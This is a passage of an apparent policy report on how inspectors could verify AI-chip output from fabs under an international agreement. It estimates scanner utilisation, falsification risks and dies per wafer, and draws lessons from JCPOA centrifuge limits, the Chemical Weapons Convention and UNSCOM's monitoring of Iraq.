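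The recorded hours also depend on how the fab labels them. When engineers work on a scanner that can't run, some fabs may record the time as engineering and others as downtime. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* recommends downtime. A state that wanted to hide production could record it as engineering time. SMIC plans to keep about 5% of its capacity for research and development, according to TrendForce. On a line that makes 45,000 wafers a month, 5% is 2,250 wafers, enough for 135,000 large dies before subtracting defective ones.

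In the version of E10 that the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, uses for machine-vision systems, non-scheduled time is neither uptime nor downtime. If a fab switched off a scanner for lack of orders, those hours would therefore add nothing to uptime, although the scanner might be running again within days. Inspectors should count its non-scheduled hours as spare capacity unless the machine can't run.

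### Reported use of scanners

Availability figures, such as the 90% for ordinary EUV scanners and 95% for DUV scanners used earlier, are easier to find than utilisation figures.

The best public evidence of utilisation is the number of wafers that scanners expose. In *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, Chen (2023) used ASML's cumulative totals and filled in the missing quarters with a fitted curve. He found that the average EUV scanner exposed 904 wafers a day in late 2022, or fewer than 40 an hour. He concludes that if the scanners exposed at least 120 wafers an hour while running, they must have been idle more than 60% of the time.

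However, inspectors can't tell an idle scanner from a slow one by its total number of exposures. At 120 wafers an hour, 904 wafers take 7.5 hours, which is 35% of the 21.6 hours a day that a scanner with 90% availability can run. At the 75 wafers an hour that Patel assumes, they take 12 hours, or 56%. Inspectors would need each scanner's running hours as well as its exposures to tell which speed is right.

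ASML's *DUV lithography systems* says the latest immersion scanners have demonstrated output of more than 6,000 wafers a day. For an NXT:2050i, 6,000 wafers would be 85% of nameplate capacity. The figure reflects what a busy machine can do, not average output.

Utilisation can fall quickly when demand weakens. SMIC reported that its utilisation fell by five percentage points to 92.1% in the third quarter of 2022. It blamed lower demand, annual maintenance at some fabs and newly added capacity, so idle machines explain only part of the drop. Totals from Maas and colleagues imply that EUV scanners worldwide averaged about 23,000 exposures each per month in the first quarter of 2023, a sixth less than the 2022 average. The totals don't show whether chipmakers switched scanners off, ran them more slowly or had new ones that weren't yet working.

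### Reported use of whole fabs

Chipmakers publish utilisation for their fabs more often than for their tools, but they calculate it differently. SMIC divides the wafers it produced in a quarter by its own estimate of its capacity for that quarter, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026).

The SMIC figures in the table are from 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*. The 2025 average for Hua Hong is from Hua Hong Semiconductor's annual results, and the other figures are from Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026).

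| Company or group | Period | Reported utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Third quarter of 2025 | 95.8% |
| SMIC | Second quarter of 2026 | 93.7% |
| SMIC | Third quarter of 2026 | 97.3% |
| Hua Hong | Average for 2025 | 106.1% |
| Hua Hong | Second quarter of 2026 | Nearly 103% |
| Ten largest foundries, 8-inch lines only | First half of 2026 | 88% |

Hua Hong made 6% more wafers than its stated capacity, which shows that stated capacity is a planning number and not a physical limit. Inspectors who treated it as a ceiling would have judged the company's real output impossible. The average for 8-inch lines is weak evidence about AI chips, which are made on 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafers.

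A company-wide utilisation figure can also hide large changes on advanced lines. These lines make up about a tenth of SMIC's capacity, so if their utilisation rose from 60% to 90%, the overall figure would rise by only three percentage points, less than it rose between the second and third quarters of 2026.

SMIC's public figures for output and sales don't match closely enough to reveal such a change either. Its capacity grew from 1.097 million to 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month during the third quarter. Running at 97.3% of its average capacity for the quarter, it made about 3.23 million wafers, but it sold 3.03 million. The difference equals roughly 29,000 wafers of 300 millimetres a month, which is within the range of estimates for SMIC's entire advanced output. Unsold stock, research wafers and differences in definition could easily explain the gap, but an inspectorate would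 need the fab's own records to know whether they do.

### Instruments and logs on the machines

To catch a fab that under-reports its output, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power systems, and monitoring purchases and the chips leaving the site.

Some of the instruments for measuring tool use already exist. According to Sun, in *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM)*, SEMI has added to the measures of work in E10 both laser pulse counts, which would apply to immersion scanners, and running hours for the radio-frequency generators that etch and deposition tools use to make plasma. The number of pulses per wafer depends on the dose and the field size, so inspectors would have to calibrate the pulse count for each product. A count of wafers exposed would be simpler and would reveal less about the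 process.

Fab software can read a tool's condition through another SEMI standard, E116. The tool reports whether it is idle, busy or blocked by an error, and can do so for the whole machine or for each module, according to Kontron AIS's *SEMI E116*. The software translates these signals into E10 states. In Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model*, idle becomes standby, busy becomes productive and blocked becomes unscheduled downtime.

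The basic signals don't identify the other three E10 states: engineering, scheduled downtime and non-scheduled time. The fab's staff or its planning system presumably supplies those labels, which makes them the easiest part of the record to falsify. A scanner is busy whether it exposes a test wafer or an AI processor, so inspectors should start from the total busy hours and ask the fab to justify any it attributes to experiments. They should also record the signals at the machine, before the data reaches a database the fab can edit.

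Vendors may have a separate record of use. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes part of the 2025 growth in ASML's service and upgrade sales to some customers using their lithography tools more. This suggests that some of ASML's charges depend on use. If so, its invoices could help confirm a fab's logs, as could its remote connection to the tools where a fab allows one.

A power meter reveals very little about the manufacturing process, but its readings are hard to convert into a wafer count. ASML says the energy an EUV scanner uses per wafer pass has fallen by 57% since 2018. A current scanner could therefore expose 2.3 times as many wafers as a 2018 scanner with the same electricity, so inspectors would need a separate conversion for each model. A meter for the whole fab would be even less useful, because clean-room fans and vacuum pumps keep running when production slows.

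### Materials going in and chips coming out

Every wafer start needs a blank wafer, so the number of blanks a fab uses sets an upper limit on its starts. Inspectors would calculate the number used by adding the fab's purchases to its opening stock and subtracting its closing stock. The true number of production wafers would be lower, because fabs also use blanks to test their tools. Photoresist use tracks exposures instead of starts, but the amount used per exposure varies with the product and the coating machine.

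Masks are a better guide to which chips a fab makes than to how many. One set can print a hundred wafers or many thousands, so a fab could increase its output of an existing chip without ordering another set. A chipmaker that makes its own masks may also leave no outside record of them. SMIC makes masks for its customers itself, according to 文.

Monitoring a fab's exits is the most direct check on its output. At 25 wafers to a carrier, a fab that makes 45,000 wafers a month would send out about 60 carriers a day, few enough for inspectors or cameras to count. But wafers spend about three months on the line, so the count would reflect wafers started about three months earlier. The fab could also keep finished wafers out of the count by storing them inside.

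| Method | What it shows | How someone could falsify it | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure or pulse counters | Work done by each scanner | Replace or reset the counter, or attribute exposures to tests | Total volume, and dose if pulses are included |
| Tool-state logs | Busy, idle and blocked hours | Change labels or edit the database | Timing of process steps, if the logs cover each module |
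| Power meters | When a machine is working hard | Use an unmetered supply | Very few |
| Wafer and resist purchases | Upper limits on starts and exposures | Buy through another firm or use hidden stocks | Suppliers, prices and expansion plans |
| Mask records | Which products the fab can make | Leave out masks made in-house | Customers' chip designs |
| Monitoring of exits | Finished wafers or chips | Store them on site or hide them in other shipments | Shipments to each customer |

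Exposure counters and exit monitoring would work well together, because a fab would have to falsify two different kinds of record to hide extra production. Mask records expose the most valuable secrets, so inspectors should ask only for the number of masks per product and not for the patterns on them. None of these methods would reliably catch a fab whose managers had prepared a consistent false record, but its employees might report it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many claims, including those about chip production.

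### Raising output without buying a machine

Idle capacity lets a state increase production while its list of machines stays the same. The disclosed records of the fab with 20 EUV scanners implied an installed capacity of 62,000–90,000 wafers a month. If the true figure is 75,000, the fab makes 45,000 wafers a month at 60% utilisation and 67,500 at 90%, an increase of 50%.

To add those 22,500 wafers while staying at 60% utilisation, the fab would have to buy ten more scanners for about $3.4 billion at Patel's price. The purchase would take months or years, and ASML and other states would probably notice it. Running its existing scanners during their idle hours would instead require only wafers, masks, staff and enough spare capacity in the other tool groups.

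The output of AI chips could grow by much more than 50%. Suppose 20% of the fab's 45,000 wafers, or 9,000, go to AI processors. If all 22,500 extra wafers also go to AI, that number rises to 31,500, or 3.5 times as many, without reducing any existing customer's supply.

A busy fab has little idle capacity to use, but it can take wafers away from other products. With the same 45,000 wafers, the fab could double its AI production by cutting other products from 36,000 wafers to 27,000. Its utilisation would stay the same, so an inspectorate that tracked only utilisation would miss the change. For SMIC, at 97.3% utilisation, switching products would be the main way to increase AI output quickly.

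Fabs rarely plan to use every available hour, because queues grow quickly as a tool gets busier. In a simple queueing model, the average wait is proportional to

u / (1 − u),

where u is utilisation. The ratio is 1.5 at 60% and 9 at 90%, so wafers would wait six times as long at each busy group of tools. Real fabs schedule their wafers more carefully than the model assumes, but a sudden increase would still lengthen the time on the line. The first extra chips might therefore take more than three months to appear.

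That delay gives inspectors time to notice the increase if they see the exposure counts early. If the state reports idle hours every 90 days, a fab could raise production just after one report and start 67,500 extra wafers before the next. Monthly exposure totals would reduce this to 22,500, and an automatic weekly total to about 5,000. How much warning other states need depends on how quickly the extra chips would let a state break out of the agreement.

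### From wafers to AI chips

To convert wafers into AI chips, inspectors need to know how many dies fit on each wafer, how many of them work and what share of wafers the fab gives to AI products. The first is the easiest to calculate. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

G = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A),

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. On a 300-millimetre wafer, a die of 858 square millimetres, the largest an ordinary scanner can print in one exposure, gives G = 60. A die of 600 square millimetres gives about 90. Inspectors can measure the die in a finished chip, so this number should cause few disputes.

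Yield also depends on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of perfect dies is

Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 42% of the 858-square-millimetre dies would be perfect, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. One wafer would then yield about 25 perfect large dies or 50 smaller ones, though each of the smaller dies would do less work. Chipmakers can also sell many imperfect dies by switching off the damaged parts, so the commercial yield is usually higher than the formula suggests. Only the chipmaker's test records show the real figure.

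The share of wafers used for AI products is the hardest figure for outsiders to find. SMIC divides all its wafer revenue into five categories: smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industry and cars. Any AI processors for data centres must therefore be counted in one of these.

Inspectors could estimate the share by checking carriers at random as they leave the fab. The fab in the example ships about 21,600 carriers a year. If each carrier holds one product and a fifth of the carriers contain AI dies, inspectors would have to check about 1,500 to estimate the share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. They could recognise large processor dies by sight without examining the circuits.

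### Combining the ranges

The number of working AI dies a month is

installed capacity × utilisation × AI share × dies per wafer × yield.

With the central figures for the fab, and a yield of 60%, this gives

75,000 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 60 × 0.60 = 324,000.

If inspectors had only the list of machines, they would have to assume that the fab ran at full capacity, made only AI processors and had no defects. At a generous ceiling of 120,000 wafers a month, 20 scanners could then produce 7.2 million dies a month, 22 times the central estimate. The table shows how far two levels of access would narrow the range. Apart from the installed capacity and the number of dies per wafer, the ranges are invented.

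| Factor | From annual averages | With exposure counters, carrier checks and test records |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, wafers a month | 62,000–90,000 | Not needed |
| Utilisation | 55–65% | Not needed |
| Wafers made a month | 34,100–58,500 | 42,750–47,250 |
| Share given to AI | 15–25% | 18–22% |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 60 |
| Yield | 50–70% | 55–65% |
| Working AI dies a month | 153,000–614,000 | 254,000–405,000 |

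Annual averages alone would be enough to show that a declaration of 100,000 or 700,000 dies a month was inconsistent with the machines. But a state could declare 160,000 and make 600,000, since both figures are consistent with the machines. It would then be hiding 440,000 dies a month, or more than five million a year.

This worst case requires every factor to be at the edge of its range. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and combining them statistically would narrow the range to about 210,000–440,000. Assuming independence may be reasonable for errors in measuring scanner speed, but it isn't safe for the AI share or the yield, since a dishonest state could falsify both in the same direction.

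With the better records, inspectors could reject any declaration below 254,000 or above 405,000 dies a month. A state could still hide up to about 150,000 dies a month, or 1.8 million a year. That amount would be small in a world that makes tens of millions of AI chips a year, but serious if the agreement allowed the state only two million.

The agreement could avoid part of this error by limiting AI wafers instead of working dies, because the calculation would then not depend on yield. The range for the same fab would be about 7,700–10,400 AI wafers a month, with the highest figure 35% above the lowest, compared with 60% for dies. But a state could make more chips under the same limit as its yield improved. If inspectors have access to packaging plants, they could count the finished chips there and use the wafer estimate to look for dies that never arrived.

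## What centrifuge counting and dual-use equipment monitoring show

Nuclear inspectors face a similar task when they judge how much enriched uranium a country could make with its centrifuges. The most detailed rules come from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal between Iran, six other countries and the European Union. Its negotiators had to account for idle machines, centrifuge models with very different outputs, and the possibility that Iran would build more centrifuges in secret.

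### What the Iran deal limited

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while nuclear weapons typically use uranium with about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises this share by spinning uranium hexafluoride (UF6) gas so that the lighter uranium-235 collects nearer the centre. One machine does very little enrichment, so plants connect them in cascades, which in Iran usually contain about 170 machines.

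Before the JCPOA, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges, about 9,900 of which were enriching uranium, according to *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center. The deal's *Annex I* let Iran keep 6,104 installed for production, all IR-1s, its oldest and weakest model. Only the 5,060 at the Natanz plant were allowed to enrich uranium.

| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
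| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 IR-1s | 10 years |
| Centrifuges at the underground Fordow plant | 1,044 IR-1s, with no uranium | 15 years |
| Newer models | Tests of single machines and small groups, such as ten IR-4s | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, measured as UF6 | 15 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | Full inventory under surveillance | 20 years |

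Iran had to move the surplus machines to a hall at Natanz, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them continuously. Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace one that had failed, and only after inspectors had confirmed the failure. It also had to remove the surplus pipework and the devices that control the centrifuges' speed, so it couldn't simply put the machines back. In one test cascade, the centrifuges stayed in place, but Iran had to remove their rotors and inject epoxy resin into the pipes.

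The deal also covered production. Iran could make new IR-1s only if its stock of spares fell to 500, and no faster than existing ones broke. Inspectors could count and number every rotor tube and bellows (a flexible section of the rotor). Iran also had to declare the machine tools that make these parts. The nearest equivalent for scanners would be for Zeiss to declare the projection optics it makes for ASML.

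### Separative work and breakout time

Enrichment has its own version of scanner-equivalents. A separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of splitting uranium into a richer and a poorer stream, and it depends on both the amount of uranium and how far the concentrations change. Each centrifuge model has a yearly output in SWU. Breakout time, the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, is then

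T = W / (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …),

where W is the separative work required, n is the number of machines of each model, and s is the yearly output of one such machine.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that a state starting from natural uranium needs about 5,000 SWU to make enough material for one bomb (W). If an IR-1 produces 1 SWU a year, the 5,060 machines at Natanz would take almost exactly a year, which was the American goal for breakout time.

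However, nobody outside Iran knew how much an IR-1 produced. In the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, Heinonen and Simon Henderson reported that Washington used 0.9–1.0 SWU and Tehran 0.66. They also calculated 1.3 SWU from a remark by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. For 5,060 machines, the formula gives a breakout time of 18 months at 0.66 SWU and nine months at 1.3. Heinonen and Henderson therefore wanted the deal to cap total capacity at 5,000 SWU a year, as well as the number of machines.

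Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defends the assumption of 1 SWU. Iran wanted to present its programme as an accomplished fact, so it had little reason to hide how well its machines worked. A chipmaker under a production cap would have an incentive to hide this. The deal called for the parties to agree, before it took effect, on how to measure the performance of three centrifuge models. States could likewise agree in advance on a test dose and wafer layout for measuring scanners.

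The weights mattered more once Iran stopped observing the limits. The June 2025 estimates in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) show how little a simple count would have revealed by then. The paper's figures for output per machine are operating estimates, which for the newer models are below the nominal figure. The table adds up the paper's figures for the two main plants.

| Model | Machines operating, May 2025 | SWU a year per machine | Total SWU a year |
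|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 7,248 | 0.8 | 5,798 |
| IR-2m | 5,394 | 4 | 21,576 |
| IR-4 | 2,088 | 4 | 8,352 |
| IR-6 | 1,742 | 6.6 | 11,497 |
| All | 16,472 | | 47,223 |

IR-1s made up 44% of the centrifuges but only 12% of the capacity. The best centrifuge model did eight times the work of the worst, whereas the fastest of ASML's ordinary EUV scanners is about twice as fast as the slowest. An unweighted count is therefore less misleading for scanners than it was for centrifuges.

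The stock of partly enriched uranium affects breakout time even more than the machines do, because most of the work goes into the early stages of enrichment. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that enriching enough uranium for a weapon takes about 4,000 SWU starting from natural uranium but only 96 starting from uranium already at 60%. At 130 SWU a day, the machines in the table would need a month in the first case and, in theory, less than a day in the second. This is why the deal capped the stock as well as the machines. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* attributes the breakout time of more than a year to the two limits together. An agreement that capped scanners but let a state store unlimited processor dies and memory stacks would have no equivalent of the cap on stock.

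### Installed, operating and enriching

The IAEA's reports distinguish installed centrifuges from working ones. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025), for example, lists cascades as planned, installed or operating. A cascade counts as operating once Iran has fed it with UF6 and collected the product.

| Plant and model | Cascades planned | Installed | Operating |
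|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, IR-1 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Natanz, IR-2m | 39 | 39 | 31 |
| Natanz, IR-4 | 30 | 23 | 12 |
| Natanz, IR-6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fordow, IR-1 | None (due for replacement) | 6 | 6 |
| Fordow, IR-6 | 16 | 10 | 7 |

All 22 idle cascades contained newer models. If each had 174 machines, starting them would have added about 16,700 SWU a year, raising the capacity in the previous table by 35% without any new centrifuges. A chipmaker could likewise raise output by starting idle scanners, without acquiring new ones.

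The category of operating cascades can also overstate activity. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) notes that the IAEA separates cascades that have enriched uranium at some time from those enriching when inspectors visit. Counting only the latter, about 10,000 centrifuges were enriching in May 2024. The institute's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) gives early 2025 figures of almost 16,900 enriching out of about 20,600 installed, which was 82% of the machines but only 74% of the installed capacity.

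The status entries in a scanner declaration could make the same distinction by separating scanners that have ever processed production wafers from those processing them on the day of a visit.

### How inspectors lost count

The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to drop its commitments the next year and stopped implementing the rest in February 2021. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and count cascades there, but they could no longer check the stored machines or the workshops that made new ones. In June 2022, Iran removed the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal.

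The IAEA concluded that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of the centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made, and could not restore it. If inspectors returned to the workshops, they could count every machine Iran showed them, but they could not tell how many others it had made in the meantime, because no outside company had sold Iran the machines or kept a list of them.

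Even a small gap of this kind matters. Iran Watch, a project that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, calculates that if Iran made 10% more centrifuges than it installed between February 2021 and May 2025, it would have over 1,300 spare advanced machines. At 4 SWU a year each, and using Lincy and Milhollin's figure of 4,000 SWU per weapon, these could enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon in about nine months. Starting with uranium already enriched to 60%, they would need about a week.

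In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025), the three declared enrichment plants had over 20,000 centrifuges before the attacks. The bombs also hit centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The IAEA withdrew its inspectors and lost track of both the centrifuges and the enriched uranium.

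The attacks probably destroyed many machines, but they made the count less certain. Iran Watch thinks some of the nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges that were installed but idle may be salvageable, since a centrifuge at rest is less vulnerable to vibration and power cuts. A year later, the IAEA still had no access to any of the four declared enrichment plants. It wrote in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could give no information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory. One of the four plants, at Isfahan, had never been inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next morning, on the day inspectors planned to visit. In November 2026, the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

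A similar interruption would damage a count of ASML's scanners less, because the company's sales records would still exist. Scanners made in China would have no such outside record, so it would be wise to start monitoring the factories that make them while they produce only a few.

### Capacity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, legally defines capacity for equipment that can make many products. A plant's production capacity is the amount of a specific chemical it could make in a year, using the process it actually uses or plans to use. The convention treats this as equal to the plant's nameplate capacity, which is the output demonstrated in one or more test runs under conditions that maximise it. If there is no nameplate figure, the convention uses the design capacity, which is the same output calculated theoretically.

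This definition leaves out actual use, so a plant that could make 100 tonnes a year has that capacity even if it has stood idle since it opened. But the definition depends on the process. For a fab, that would mean stating capacity in wafers of a given type, not just scanner throughput.

The convention limits equipment where the risk is greatest. A state may keep one small facility to make the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as protective research. The convention limits both the quantity made and the size of the facility's reaction vessels, which may hold up to 100 litres each and 500 litres in total, not counting vessels of 5 litres or less. Inspectors can check a vessel's volume at any time, but the only evidence of last year's output may be written records.

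The Chemical Weapons Convention required members that had made chemical weapons to close their production plants and then destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. Closing a plant included disconnecting equipment and blocking pipes with metal plates. Members declared 97 plants and eventually destroyed 74 and converted 23. These results apply only to declared plants. Syria declared 27 of the 97 after it joined in 2013, but the organisation that administers the convention never accepted its declaration as complete. The organisation's investigators later attributed chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018 to Syrian government forces.

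### Tagged equipment in Iraq

Before 1991, the IAEA mainly inspected nuclear sites that states had declared, and Baker notes that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite these inspections. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council imposed a much more intrusive system on Iraq. A special commission, UNSCOM, monitored equipment that could make missiles, chemical weapons or biological weapons, while the IAEA monitored nuclear equipment. Much of this equipment, such as fermenters and precision machine tools, also had civilian uses.

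Iraq had to declare its dual-use sites and equipment and update the declarations every six months. Inspectors made a baseline survey of each site, attached numbered tags to important machines and installed cameras. From 1996, Iraq and the exporting countries both had to report sales of listed equipment to Iraq, so inspectors could compare the two accounts. A scanner declaration would need similar measures.

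The system had trouble with machines whose purpose Iraq had misdescribed. When inspectors first visited a plant called Al Hakam in 1991, Iraq told them the plant made animal feed, and its fermenters were consistent with that. But UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria in 1988, when its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents at Al Hakam. Records of photoresist or blank wafers could expose a false account of a fab in the same way, though the discrepancy would probably be much smaller.

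Tags and cameras also depended on access. When Iraq barred American inspectors in late 1997, UNSCOM reported that Iraq had moved important equipment out of the cameras' view. Iraq said it was protecting the machines from an expected American attack, and Iran's foreign minister gave a similar explanation in 2025. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

When inspectors returned to Iraq, they found that it had rebuilt several rocket-motor casting chambers that had been destroyed under UNSCOM supervision. It had also repaired some of its destroyed chemical equipment and installed it at a plant making chlorine and phenol. But Iraq had not restarted the weapons programmes that many governments suspected. American intelligence concluded in 2002 that Iraq was making chemical weapons again, but the American-led search after the 2003 invasion found no evidence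 of this. Monitoring and sanctions had apparently worked better than outsiders believed. After the inspectors left, governments based their estimates on what Iraq might have done with its equipment, and those estimates were much too high.

Many of the machines later disappeared. In October 2004, the IAEA told the Security Council that satellite images showed the dismantling of entire buildings that had held tagged equipment, including flow-forming machines of the kind that can make centrifuge rotors. Inspectors can use a tag to identify a machine they find, but not to locate a missing one.

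### How far the comparison holds

Enrichment inspectors have evidence that fab inspectors would lack. They can weigh a cylinder of uranium, measure its enrichment and compare the result with the plant's accounts. They can also swab surfaces for tiny particles. In January 2023, the IAEA found particles enriched to 84% at Fordow, although Iran had declared production only up to 60%. The IAEA later verified that Iran had not accumulated any material above 60%. Baker finds no obvious AI analogue for material accounting or environmental sampling. Blank wafers are a weak substitute for uranium because every kind of chip needs them, and a scanner carries no residue showing that it has printed AI processors.

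Counting machines is more important for chips than it was in Iran, where other states used the count mainly to estimate how quickly Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The count is also harder to interpret, because chipmaking has no sign of a violation as clear as uranium enriched to 90%, which no ordinary power reactor uses.

A secret EUV fab would be far harder to equip and hide than a secret centrifuge plant. Iran could build centrifuges in its own workshops, and each took up only about a square metre of floor. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges would fit in a space the size of two ice hockey rinks and could enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon in four months. Chip inspectors would have a smaller advantage with immersion scanners, and a smaller one still with bonders.

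Chip inspectors would also usually have more time. Heinonen expected the IAEA to detect an open violation within about two weeks, but thought detecting a concealed one could take three months, because laboratories need at least two months to analyse the first samples. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. A country might be able to move a few centrifuges in that time, but it could hardly empty a fab of its scanners without leaving traces.

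To illustrate how a breakout time for chips might work, suppose other states would regard five million extra AI processors as dangerous. A fab with an installed capacity of 75,000 wafers a month, 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 60% could finish 2.7 million working dies a month if it made nothing else. The first wafers would take about three months to get through the line, and finishing five million dies would take just under two more, for a total of roughly five months. If the state already had two million dies in storage, the total would fall to about four months. These are worst-case estimates, like most centrifuge estimates, because they assume that the state has enough memory and packaging capacity.

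### What to do with idle scanners

The precedents suggest four ways to treat a scanner that its owner isn't using.

| Treatment | Precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Declare it and leave it in place | Iran's idle cascades | Inspectors could see the spare capacity, and see Iran start using it |
| Seal or disable it | Surplus centrifuges at Natanz | Continuous monitoring lasted until Iran ended it in 2021 |
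| Remove or destroy it | Chemical weapons plants, Iraqi missile equipment | Most stayed out of use, but Iraq repaired some |
| Count it in full | Capacity under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors don't need to know whether the plant is running |

Declaring idle machines is the cheapest option, but it gives little protection because they can be started quickly. Iran put four more cascades of IR-2m centrifuges into operation between two quarterly IAEA reports in early 2025. A fab with a working scanner and spare tools around it could probably bring those tools into production faster than that.

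Sealing a machine slows a state down if the machine takes a long time to restart. Critics of the Iran deal said Iran could reinstall its stored centrifuges during a breakout. Brookings answered that Iran had needed two years to install about 11,000 machines, and that inspectors would notice such an effort. Even at that average pace, however, if Iran had started with 5,060 machines and added stored ones, each providing 1 SWU a year, breakout time would have fallen from a year to about eight and a half months. Inspectors would still have had warning when they saw the machines leave storage.

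Brookings argues that destroying Iran's surplus centrifuges would have been a mistake. Without spares, Iran would have demanded the right to keep making IR-1s, and legitimate production would have made secret production harder to spot. The argument is weaker for ASML's scanners, since any replacement would appear in the company's sales records, but it applies fully to Chinese-made scanners and to bonders. Also, few chipmakers would agree to destroy a working machine worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

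I think idle scanners should count in full unless the owner lets inspectors disable them. Inspectors could take away the light source or another module that is hard to replace, and return it if a declared scanner failed, like the one-for-one replacements at Natanz. A disabled machine could then count for less, according to how long it would take to restart. If a restart takes r months and the agreement measures capacity over T months, the machine's weight would be

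1 − r/T.

A scanner that needs six months to restart could produce at most half a year's output in the next twelve months, so it would count as half a scanner. If inspectors lost access to its stored modules, it would count as a full scanner again, because other states could no longer tell whether the restart had begun.
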